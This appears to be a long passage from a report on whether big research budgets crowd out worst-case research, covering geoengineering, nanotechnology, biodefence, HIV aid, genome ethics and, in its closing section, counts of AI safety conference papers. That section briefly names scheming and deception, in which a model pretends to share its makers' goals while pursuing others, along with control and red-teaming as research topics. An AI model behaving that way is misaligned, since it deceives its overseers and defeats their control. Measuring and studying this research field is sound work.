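Martin and colleagues treat intervention as preparation for catastrophe, since a society facing the collapse of an ice sheet or an ocean current might have nothing else that works fast enough. Much of the research doesn't fit this description. Some of the NCAR simulations hold warming near 1.5 °C under a middle scenario, a fairly likely future in which geoengineering would supplement ordinary climate policy. Stardust is developing a product, and campaign groups do no research.

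Opponents of solar geoengineering see it as a catastrophe in its own right, partly because of termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a country suddenly stopped using it. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), in *Geoengineering*, warn of new ecological and security threats. Climate negotiators share some of this fear. Those surveyed by Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2025), in *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification*, expected one country's use of the technology to provoke conflict and thought a military response was a real possibility. Yet negotiators from poorer countries were more supportive of developing it, even though several of their governments have opposed its use.

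Research on termination shock and on emergency use clearly counts as tail-risk research, whichever side is right about the technology. Public accounts don't separate this work from the rest, so the $267 million is an upper limit on funding for worst-case research in the field, probably well above the actual amount, and a poor measure of the taboo's effect.

### Whether it weakens emission cuts

The main argument for keeping research on reflecting sunlight, or solar geoengineering, out of the mainstream is that governments and companies might cut emissions less. The method looks extremely cheap. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) gives an estimate of about $2.25 billion a year, over a thousand times less than deep cuts in emissions. If emissions cuts slowed, carbon dioxide would go on accumulating, the oceans would go on acidifying, and the world would need more and more cooling, with a worse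 shock if the cooling ever stopped. This concern is called *moral hazard*, the insurance term for people taking less care because they have cover. In the law professor Albert Lin's version, a government that researches geoengineering is like the insurer and the public is like the insured. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, by the economist Gernot Wagner, treats the term as a misnomer for plain crowding out, the fear being that research on an emergency measure will displace mainstream climate work.

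*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) uses an economic model to show how this could happen. In the model, cooling the planet reduces the damage from each tonne of carbon, so the best carbon tax falls, emissions rise and fossil fuel companies gain value. Geoengineering also delays research on removing carbon from the air until atmospheric carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, against roughly 430 today. But the model concerns a world that already uses geoengineering and responds rationally to lower damage. It takes experiments to test whether research alone, or even news of it, has any such effect.

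Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested whether reading about solar geoengineering changes people's support for climate action. They recruited 2,500 Americans for a study of "current topics", a description that hid its purpose. Everyone read short texts on abortion and gene editing, plus one on solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or racism. Participants earned small sums by answering questions about the texts and could give the money to climate charities. The researchers also counted clicks on climate petitions and asked about support for a carbon tax. Among the 2,284 people who passed the checks, reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and further tests gave evidence against any large effect.

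For *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner bought Facebook ads for an American environmental group and showed them to about 340,000 users. Some ads presented geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy, and others mentioned only clean technology. Users were about equally likely to support the group either way. A "like" is a small commitment, but the users did not know they were in an experiment. Earlier studies had found effects in both directions. In one by Raimi and colleagues, support for emission cuts fell when people read a description of geoengineering so optimistic that little else seemed necessary.

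A newer experiment makes the reassuring results look less general. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, had people play a game in which they could cooperate to prevent a shared loss. Players generally cooperated more when geoengineering was an option, perhaps because it frightened them. But they cooperated less as the technology became more effective and its results more certain. Researchers aim to produce that certainty, so early experiments with a vague and alarming technology may not be good evidence of attitudes to a proven one.

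Research can also damage a technology's reputation. In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021), an article for Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker recall an earlier proposal to fertilise the ocean with iron so that algae would absorb carbon. Critics warned of moral hazard then too, but after more than a dozen experiments at sea, scientists doubted that the method worked well and governments lost interest. Bodansky and Parker also point out that Britain discussed geoengineering openly after 2009 and still cut its emissions by over 30 per cent in about a decade, though they accept that nobody knows how far emissions would have fallen without the discussion. Together with the game, the iron experiments suggest that the effect of research depends on what it finds, which nobody can know in advance.

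The experiments all test ordinary people, who do not set national targets. Olaf Corry, who studies the politics of climate technology, raised this objection in an online discussion with the climate scientist MacCracken (2025), calling it a "huge leap" to go from small effects on public opinion to the view that moral hazard should not discourage research. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* also says that companies and governments could behave very differently from the public. There is no evidence so far that fossil fuel companies are funding the field, though some donors remain anonymous. Campaigners once feared that adaptation would undermine emission cuts too, but it is now an accepted part of climate policy.

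The evidence on moral hazard is therefore too weak to justify a ban on research and too narrow to justify dismissing the concern. Fear of moral hazard nevertheless helped to end SCoPEx and inspired a campaign against public grants, years before anyone had properly tested whether the fear was justified.

### Molecular nanotechnology

A large programme can also exclude a worst case that helped to win it attention. In 1981 K. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, proposed that scientists could design proteins that would build more capable molecular machines. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", tiny machines that would position reactive molecules exactly and so make almost anything, including copies of themselves. In one of the book's examples, a machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same. After ten hours there are about 68 billion machines.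 In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if their raw materials had not run out long before. Drexler warned that a replicator able to feed on ordinary matter could destroy the living world, a possibility that became known as "grey goo".

Drexler's book made nanotechnology famous. He helped found the Foresight Institute to promote the idea and prepare for its dangers, and in 1992 he testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which received more than $400 million in its first year and over $1 billion a year by 2006. How much Drexler's vision contributed to this is debatable, since chemists and materials scientists had their own strong reasons to want the money. The initiative defined nanotechnology in a way that suited them, as the control of matter at about 1 to 100 billionths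 of a metre, where materials often behave unusually. This definition included coatings, catalysts and computer chips but left out assemblers.

Three months after Clinton's speech, Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that self-replicating machines were so dangerous that scientists should give up some lines of research, which gave the new programme a public relations problem. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a spherical carbon molecule and had urged Congress to fund the initiative, answered in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He argued that a machine would have to hold every atom involved in a chemical reaction to control it, and that there isn't enough room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were moving.

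Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers, since enzymes and ribosomes already build complicated molecules by bringing the right parts together. Smalley asked whether the machines would then work in water, as enzymes do. If so, he said, they could not make steel or silicon chips, and if not, he wanted to know what chemistry they would use. Drexler pointed to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which describes machines that push reactive molecules together in a vacuum. Smalley did not accept this, and closed by complaining about the effect of discussing such machines, telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

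President George W. Bush signed a nanotechnology law the same month. Drexler's supporters had wanted an official study of molecular manufacturing, but the law requested one on "molecular self-assembly", a phrase that also describes ordinary chemistry. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published the result in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*. Its committee did consider Drexler's proposals, but neither endorsed them nor declared them impossible. It found that theoretical calculations were possible, but that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would eventually be. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

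People who think the programme marginalised a real risk can point to the timing. Officials and scientists had just won a large budget and feared that the public would reject nanotechnology as Europeans had rejected genetically modified food. They had an interest in declaring the frightening version of nanotechnology impossible, and some did so with more confidence than the 2006 committee found justified. The initiative did fund research on a different danger, whether nanoparticles harm people and wildlife.

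There is also a good case that the scientists judged correctly. Drexler had calculations but no working device and no agreed first step towards one, and agencies choose between proposals partly on evidence that they will work. Nobody has since built a general-purpose assembler. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Nanotechnology* that factories would not need free-roaming replicators, so an accidental runaway was easy to avoid. They worried more about deliberate misuse. The idea could also be tested, and in 2008 a British research council funded Philip Moriarty, a physicist who had publicly criticised Drexler's proposals, to try some of the basic steps for building diamond with a microscope tip.

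The second reading explains the funding decisions better, but it doesn't fully explain the hostility. People who submit weak proposals are usually just rejected, not accused of frightening children as Drexler was. The loss to worst-case research so far looks small, because the danger depends on machines that do not exist, and declining to build them also prevented the danger. The nearest real counterpart to Drexler's replicator is the mirror bacterium, but the biologists who warned about it were insiders describing a known type of organism. Drexler was asking chemists to take seriously a danger from a machine that most of them thought impossible.

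### Whether worst cases distract from present harms

The fear that talk of worst cases distracts from present harms is now prominent in AI. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial entitled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses it as an example of critics who want to push the subject aside. These critics claim that stories about human extinction use up concern that people would otherwise have for biased decisions, false information and lost jobs.

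*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Different groups saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated statements about the different risks.

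The stories about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on concern about immediate harms varied. In the second study, participants rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Other measures of concern about immediate harms stayed the same or rose slightly. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

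This is good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people care less about discrimination. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and the participants had no money or time to divide between the two problems.

Psychologists have studied a similar idea for longer, the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, which holds that people can only worry so much, so a new threat reduces their concern about old ones. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, before and during the first wave of COVID-19. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Asked about the future of the world, 55 per cent called climate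 change the bigger threat and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

The researchers also looked at about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent in its first six months. Tweets about COVID-19 were only 1.5 per cent of the total, far too few to cause the drop simply by displacing other tweets. People were talking less about climate change but were no less worried about it. Lockdowns may have contributed by ending the street protests that had kept the issue in the news.

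*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews mixed results from recessions, the pandemic and war. It describes a study in several countries by Sisco and colleagues, who found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic while worry often did not. In an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, however, Europeans were less supportive of climate policies after reading about COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after reading a message on climate alone. So worry seems fairly stable, but attention shifts easily, and support for policies sometimes shifts with it. Attention may matter more for research budgets, because newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time for meetings.

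These studies all test whether a catastrophe, real or imagined, takes concern away from an established cause. The reverse question is whether a large mainstream programme, and the everyday problems it deals with, makes people less willing to think about the worst case. Hoes and Gilardi could examine part of this, because one group read only about immediate harms, but their article gives regression estimates only for the stories about extinction. Someone else could calculate the missing estimates from their public data.

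Campaigners may choose to drop the worst case from their messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about lost jobs and damaged mental health raise public concern about AI more effectively than messages about extinction. If campaigners act on this finding, they may build more support for regulating AI while talking less about catastrophe. Funding for research on catastrophe could then rise or fall, depending on what officials do with the extra support.

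The studies also omit the people who matter most for this question, the grant officers, peer reviewers and heads of department who decide whether a programme admits a worst-case topic. Their reasons may have little to do with how worried they are about the worst case. In a useful experiment, reviewers would score the same worst-case proposal after reading about either a generous new mainstream programme or something unrelated. The experiment could also vary whether colleagues would see the scores, to help separate reviewers' private doubts about the science from fear for their reputations.

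## Money reserved for a purpose: biodefence, HIV, genome ethics and tipping points

A funder who expects reviewers to reject an unfashionable topic can reserve money for it. Reviewers then choose among proposals on that topic and can't spend the money on a more familiar one. In the model of budgets and wages, reserving money fixes the spillover share by rule. If a programme reserves 3 per cent of its budget for worst-case research, and the budget doubles while pay rises by a quarter, the reserved money pays for 60 per cent more researchers.

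The extra researchers are a gain only if they do work that nobody would have funded otherwise. Suppose an agency already spends $20 million on a subject and Congress tells it to reserve $50 million. It can count the existing projects towards the $50 million and add only $30 million. If few people know the subject, some of the $30 million goes on higher pay or weak proposals. And if the agency cuts a related programme to find the money, or the new projects hire that programme's staff, the related programme loses some of what the subject gains. The gain therefore depends heavily on who defines the purpose, who reviews the proposals and who decides afterwards which projects count.

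### Biodefence after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators, infecting 22 people and killing five. The letters came just after the attacks of 11 September and led the government to spend heavily on research into biological attack, which until then had been a minor subject. Here the large budget went to the worst case, and research on everyday infections might gain or lose as a result.

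Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of the NIH. These figures come from a reply to critics, NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005):

| NIAID | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence budget | $33 million | $42 million | $1,162 million | $1,658 million |
| Other budget | $1,744 million | $1,999 million | $2,445 million | $2,646 million |
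| Biodefence research grants | 82 | 95 | 491 | 887 |
| Other research grants | 3,168 | 3,242 | 3,478 | 3,280 |

The grant numbers for 2005 are estimates, and the 2003 budget leaves out another $371 million for buildings.

From February 2002, panels of scientists from universities, industry and government drew up the research agenda. It put the agents of smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague in the top category and less dangerous or less easily spread organisms in two lower ones. Ordinary biodefence proposals went to the same NIH review committees as proposals on any other microbe. NIAID also invited proposals on particular biodefence topics, which it funded from reserved money and reviewed with its own panels. The journalist Choi reported that eight new regional research centres, which received $350 million over five years, were exempt from the usual requirement for preliminary data. That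 was probably unavoidable, since a field that had received $42 million a year could not have produced enough preliminary results to justify the new spending.

In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter to the director of the NIH, organised by the molecular biologist Richard Ebright. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, all 758 signatories had received NIH grants for work on bacteria or fungi, or had helped to award them. They complained that research on a handful of bioweapons agents was taking money from work on diseases that mattered more to public health, such as tuberculosis and drug-resistant pneumonia (UCSF, 2005). Then 77 scientists on the NIH's staff made a similar complaint, and the director agreed to meet the organisers (Miller, in *NIH scientists criticize agency*).

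The signatories compared grants from 1996–2000 with grants from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned a priority bioweapons agent rose from 33 to 497. Grants to study harmless model microbes fell from 490 to 289 (41 per cent), and grants on disease-causing microbes outside biodefence fell from 627 to 457 (27 per cent).

NIAID objected that the second period was eight months shorter. If awards were spread evenly over time, correcting for this reduces the two falls to about 32 and 16 per cent, which are still large. NIAID's other objections are more serious. The signatories had counted grants from only four review committees, while the number of committees handling bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30, so some of the missing grants may have gone through other committees. They had also searched grant summaries for the names of diseases, and a summary can mention plague even if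 the project is not about it.

NIAID's own totals don't settle the matter either. They show that grants outside biodefence increased until 2003 and then fell by about 6 per cent, which NIAID put down to inflation and a flat budget. But the totals include HIV, allergy and immunology, so basic bacteriology could have shrunk unnoticed. NIAID also listed subjects whose funding grew between 2000 and 2004, including tuberculosis (105 per cent), hospital infections (49 per cent) and malaria (40 per cent). The NIH budget outside biodefence grew by 48 per cent over the same years, so hospital infections only kept pace with it and malaria fell behind. Biodefence money also paid for some of the growth.

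NIAID argued that the government had already decided to spend the $1.5 billion a year, and would have given it to the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security if the NIH had not taken it. Nobody can check this, but it is the right comparison to make, and it suggests that the biodefence money was not taken from other microbiology. The signatories had complained that researchers were leaving for biodefence, and NIAID did not deny it. It replied that these researchers were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease, and that influenza specialists had helped with the SARS outbreak without harm to influenza research. Both sides seem to have accepted that scientists had moved, though neither counted them.

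### What counted as biodefence

NIAID also described relabelling, which it presented as a benefit. Before 2003, its general microbiology budget paid for research on anthrax and plague. Afterwards, the biodefence budget paid for many of these studies, which freed general money for research on other microbes. Part of the rise from 33 grants to 497 may therefore have been existing research moved to the biodefence budget, and part of the new money in effect increased the general budget.

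The biodefence label was also broad, covering more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and common causes of food poisoning. Between 2000 and 2004 NIAID's spending on *Salmonella* rose by 270 per cent and on *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, by 560 per cent, and biodefence accounted for much of the increase. The signatories had listed the diseases these bacteria cause among those that deserved more money. The broad definition protected neighbouring fields of research, but it also makes the biodefence budget a poor measure of research on catastrophic attacks.

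Published totals have the same problem. *The Role of Genomics in the Identification, Prediction, and Prevention* gives close to $50 billion for biodefence between 2001 and 2009, and *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* gives about $79 billion for civilian biodefence since 2001. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* gives $1.6 billion spent against biological weapons in 2017, within a health security budget of $13 billion. The journalist Kostel explained early on that the money is hard to count because it is spread over several agencies, which often combine it with defences against chemical and nuclear threats.

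### What the money produced

Biodefence money paid for the genome sequences of most major human, animal and plant pathogens and for the centres that store the data. It also paid for high-security laboratories. *GNL In the News* (2026), from UTMB, the Texas university that hosts one of them, reports that two national and 12 regional laboratories have been in operation for nearly 20 years.

Project BioShield, a 2004 law, dealt with a different obstacle, the lack of a commercial market. A company can't expect to sell much anthrax treatment, so research alone might never have led to a product. The law guarantees a government market for drugs and vaccines nobody else would buy. ASPR (2024), the US agency for health emergencies, reports that products supported by the law have since been used in real emergencies. They include the first approved Ebola vaccine and treatment, a smallpox vaccine used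 against mpox, and an antitoxin for natural cases of botulism. ASPR also lists a nasal spray for opioid overdoses, which are an everyday problem.

Ebola is the clearest case of worst-case research that proved useful. *Ebola research funding* traces about $600 million spent between 1997 and 2013, when outbreaks were small and rare. Nearly three-quarters went to laboratory and animal studies, a fifth to the first small trials in people, and none to larger trials. During the West African epidemic of 2014–2015, funders spent $435 million in a little over a year, almost half of it on clinical trials, which were possible because earlier research had produced candidates to test. Not all of the earlier money was for biodefence, and the larger trials had to wait for an epidemic partly because researchers can't show that a vaccine protects people without one.

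*Biodefence research two decades on* (2021), a review in a medical journal, concludes that these advances justify the spending and mentions the benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic. It does not settle what the same billions would have achieved in ordinary microbiology, the question the 758 signatories had asked. Biodefence research can also add to the danger. In 2010 the FBI closed its investigation of the anthrax letters, concluding that the culprit was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, though a later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

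After more than twenty years, the reserve is in doubt. In early 2026 officials told NIAID staff to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. Staff expected both subjects to lose priority. About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget pays for work on dangerous pathogens, emerging diseases, and chemical and radiation threats. In September 2026 the NIH signed an agreement that allows it to transfer money to the Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, to develop treatments, tests and protective equipment. The Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* covers pandemic influenza and emerging diseases as well as weapons. Hull (2026), in *Global Health Watch*, reports that it runs for ten years and could move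 a significant amount of NIAID's research funding. The agreement may test NIAID's 2005 warning that another department might not have included university microbiologists.

### HIV aid and its neighbours

Researchers have measured how a large health programme affects other health programmes most thoroughly for HIV aid. This aid mostly paid for treatment and prevention, and HIV was a present disaster rather than an unlikely one. But HIV programmes compete for nurses, clinics and donors' attention, which are scarce in the same way as specialist researchers. Donors increased HIV aid rapidly after 2000. The largest programme, the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), began work in 2004 and has spent more than $100 billion.

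The political scientist Jeremy Shiffman first looked for signs that HIV money had displaced other health aid in work published between 2006 and 2009. Using donors' reports of what they had promised for each health problem, he compared HIV's share with those of other problems and tracked the sums after inflation. He concluded that HIV might have caused aid for health systems and population programmes to stagnate, but might also have helped some other causes, including the control of other infectious diseases. Trends like these can't separate the effect of HIV money from everything else that changed in those years. The basic figures are also uncertain. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* gives HIV's share of the world's health aid in 2007 as 23 or 47 per cent, depending on the source.

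Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tested whether a country that received more HIV aid than usual then received less for other diseases, after allowing for its income, its fixed characteristics and worldwide trends. They used records of money actually paid to 44 countries with serious malaria, tuberculosis and HIV from 1991 to 2007, and measured the amount of aid for other diseases, not its share of the total.

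Aid for general health systems fell by 0.09 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in HIV aid to the same country. Aid for tuberculosis did not fall, perhaps because HIV makes people far more likely to develop tuberculosis and donors treated the two together. Malaria aid fell the following year, by an estimated 11 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in HIV aid. That size can't be right, because a 10 per cent increase in HIV aid would then remove almost two-thirds of a country's malaria money, so it is safer to rely only on the direction of the estimate. Lordan and colleagues found no displacement in countries where no more than 1 per cent of adults had HIV. They also found no sign that HIV money for one country came out of other countries' health aid. But their method removes worldwide trends, so it could miss a change that affected all countries at once.

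Aid totals don't show what happens in clinics. Grépin (2012), in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery*, studied health services in sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010. HIV aid reduced childhood immunisation in some countries, especially where doctors and nurses were scarcest, but prenatal blood testing seems to have increased. This is plausibly because vaccination teams need the same workers as HIV clinics, while programmes that already test pregnant women for HIV can easily add another blood test. The results also fit the general wage mechanism.

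Studies of individual clinics were more favourable. Medical Xpress (2012) reported a study in Rwanda by Donald Shepard and colleagues, who counted vaccinations, child check-ups and hospital stays. They found neither harm nor benefit on most measures after a clinic added AIDS services, but clinics with those services did better at preventive care, including vaccination. *PEPFAR programs linked to more deliveries in health facilities by African women* (2012) found that women without HIV were more likely to give birth in a health facility where there were more HIV services. In Uganda, local health officials interviewed for *District Health Officer Perceptions of PEPFAR’s Influence on the Health System* described some benefits but complained that other priorities were neglected, few grants covered anything but HIV, and donors wanted too many reports.

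The largest study found no crowding out. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* (Gaumer, Crown and colleagues, 2023) compared 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with 67 that received little or none, from 1990 to 2018. In PEPFAR countries, vaccination against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose by 7 to 9 percentage points and deaths before the age of five fell by more than 20 per 1,000, both relative to the second group. Some of the fall in deaths must come from fewer HIV deaths, though HIV caused only about 5 per cent of child deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2003.

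The size of these effects is a reason to doubt them. PEPFAR countries started with worse health, so some may have been catching up anyway. Vaccination against those three diseases improved about as much in the countries that received the least PEPFAR money per person as in those that received the most. If PEPFAR had caused most of the gain, more money should have produced a larger one. Child mortality does fit that pattern, falling much more in the countries that received the most.

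The studies also cover different periods, which may explain part of the conflict. Grépin's ends in 2010, when countries had had little time to train staff. By 2018 PEPFAR had been training health workers for over a decade, about 340,000 of them by its own later count. Gaumer and colleagues also cite evidence that clinicians whose whole salary comes from PEPFAR spend 30 to 40 per cent of their time on other care. The effect of the aid is also hard to separate from that of the epidemic. *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa* shows that births attended by health staff, care during pregnancy and vaccination declined most where AIDS spread most. Aid went to the same places, so in a simple comparison some of the damage done by the disease would look like an effect of the aid.

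### Genome ethics

The Human Genome Project made the best-known attempt to reserve part of a scientific budget for research on the science's consequences. In 1988 James Watson, who was about to lead the project at the NIH, announced that the project would spend 3 per cent of its money on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. Congress later raised the NIH's minimum to 5 per cent, while the Department of Energy, which shared the project, kept to about 3 per cent.

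Almost nobody had funded such research on this scale before, so most of it was probably additional. Grants went to lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and later to dedicated university centres, to study how to obtain consent for genetic research, how families use test results and whether insurers would reject people with risky genes. In 1993 a task force of the programme's advisory group recommended that genetic information should not affect access to health insurance. In 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genes. Campaigners and patients deserve much of the credit for that law, but the ELSI researchers had defined the problem early.

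Critics charged that the programme was controlled by the people it was meant to examine, because the institute that sequenced genes also defined the questions and paid the researchers, who had little reason to ask whether parts of the project should go ahead at all. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the advisory group and resigned in the mid-1990s, later wrote that Watson told her he had wanted a group that would talk endlessly and achieve nothing. Watson's supporters answered that he had funded the subject when he did not have to. The advisory group had also tried to influence policy, and the NIH replaced it with other committees a few years later, but the grants continued.

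This kind of capture affects which questions researchers study more than how much research they produce. Researchers wrote a great deal about consent and privacy, which helped the project run smoothly, and less about whether to slow it down. Other subjects in bioethics may also have lost people, since young scholars go where there are grants.

### Nanotechnology safety

Congress did not reserve a fixed percentage of the US nanotechnology programme's funding for research on whether nanoparticles harm people and the environment. Agencies reported their own figures each year, and for 2006 these added up to about $38 million, or just under 3 per cent of the programme's funding.

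Two outside checks found that agencies had labelled too much as risk research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, judged that 22 of the 119 projects, with about 18 per cent of the money, were not mainly about risk. Researchers at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington counted only projects highly relevant to risk and found about $13 million. The share was therefore about 3, 2 or 1 per cent, depending on whose count is used. Agencies had an incentive to count generously, because a project on detecting nanoparticles could help both industry and safety, and they lost nothing by reporting it as safety work.

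Critics wanted Congress to reserve 10 per cent. It never did, but the reported share rose to about 5 per cent by the early 2010s, so pressure and published figures seem to have had some effect. The money paid for toxicology, an ordinary safety subject that gained from the boom. Almost none of it concerned catastrophe, and Drexler's extreme scenario got nothing.

### Forecasting tipping points

Britain's ARIA, the agency behind the geoengineering experiments, has a larger programme called *Forecasting Tipping Points*, with £81 million over five years. ARIA named 27 teams in February 2025, so they were less than halfway through at the end of 2026. They aim to build an early warning system for climate tipping points in the Greenland ice sheet and the circulation of the northern Atlantic south of Greenland. Some teams are developing cheap, tough instruments to take measurements at sea and on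 the ice, and others are improving models or looking for signs that might precede a collapse.

ARIA's money goes towards the gaps in ice-sheet models and ocean records described at the 2025 workshop on tipping points. Programme directors chose a fixed sum, so it won't grow if Britain's climate budget does. Some of the money may go to relabelled work, since glaciologists had long studied Greenland with ordinary grants. But relabelling is harder here because the aim is to forecast when the ice sheet will pass a threshold, and a team can't produce that forecast by renaming an old study of melting ice. Few people have experience of working on the ice, so ARIA can only add to the field as a whole if it trains more of them.

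### When reserved money added research

In all of these cases, reserved money was most likely to add research when it came from outside the field's existing budget. Biodefence money did, if NIAID was right about where it would otherwise have gone. Reserving a percentage of a fixed budget can't add research in the same way, because each reserved dollar comes from another project. After finding the losses in malaria aid, Lordan and colleagues suggested a compromise in which donors could reserve part of any new health money for the diseases that HIV funding was crowding out, leaving existing programmes alone.

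Staff mattered as much as money. Where health workers were scarce, HIV aid drew them away from vaccination. The better results come from a longer period, when PEPFAR was also training people. NIAID spent over a billion dollars on biodefence in the first full year of the boom, before it could have trained anyone for the work. The time needed to train staff is another reason to increase funding slowly and steadily, as Freeman and Van Reenen's arguments about the NIH suggest.

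The definition has to be narrow enough to exclude work the funder would have paid for anyway, and someone outside the programme has to apply it. Proposals to reserve a share of an AI company's compute for safety would need to meet the same conditions. The nanotechnology audits found a large gap even though nobody had tried to hide anything. But outside auditors don't choose the research questions, which was the problem with the ELSI programme. Its 5 per cent was real and additional, but the project's own institute still decided what its critics studied.

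## AI: papers and people

No rule ties spending on AI safety to spending on AI, unlike in the Human Genome Project, which tied funding for ethics research to funding for genetics. If the AI boom has enlarged safety research, it has done so through thousands of separate choices by researchers, reviewers and employers. Counts of conference papers and staff both reflect those choices, but they lead to different conclusions about whether safety's share of the field is rising.

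### Safety papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the leading ones are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a team used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by the three since 2019 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The classes were AI safety (the risks of the most advanced systems, including misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

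| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Some of this growth occurred because the conferences themselves grew, accepting 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, even with NeurIPS missing. If safety papers had stayed at 0.3 per cent of the total, there would be about 40 in 2026. The other 959 reflect a 25-fold rise in that share, mostly after 2023.

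This count is stricter than those in *Whose Safety?* and *Brainrot*, which both include far more safety papers for 2025. The gap is probably in part because this count puts papers on false or unreliable answers in a separate class. All three counts rise steeply.

The team then searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16 per cent. Nine papers are too few for a good baseline, so the earlier years together are a better comparison. Over all eight years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link, which leaves about 450 of 1,350 before 2026, or a third. The linked share has therefore roughly halved, while the number of linked papers has kept rising.

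About 85 per cent of the growth between 2019 and 2026 came from papers with no detected link to a listed organisation, though the search missed some links because it covered only the first page and the opening part of the acknowledgements. The list includes the big laboratories (Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51), so most of the new authors presumably work at universities or other companies. People outside the dedicated safety world have taken up the subject, as one would expect if the mainstream were supporting it.

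### What the papers study

Four topics account for 73 per cent of the safety papers from all eight years. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is the largest, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its makers want, has 457. Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its failures, has 286. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, in which a model pretends to share its makers' goals while pursuing others.

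How much of this is research on catastrophic misalignment depends on where one draws the line:

| Definition | Topics | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Scheming and deception; control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do); model organisms (models given a dangerous trait on purpose, for study) | 48 | 2% |
| Wider | Also scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check), monitoring, and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of ideal agents) | 292 | 13% |
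| Widest | Also interpretability and alignment training | 1,406 | 60% |

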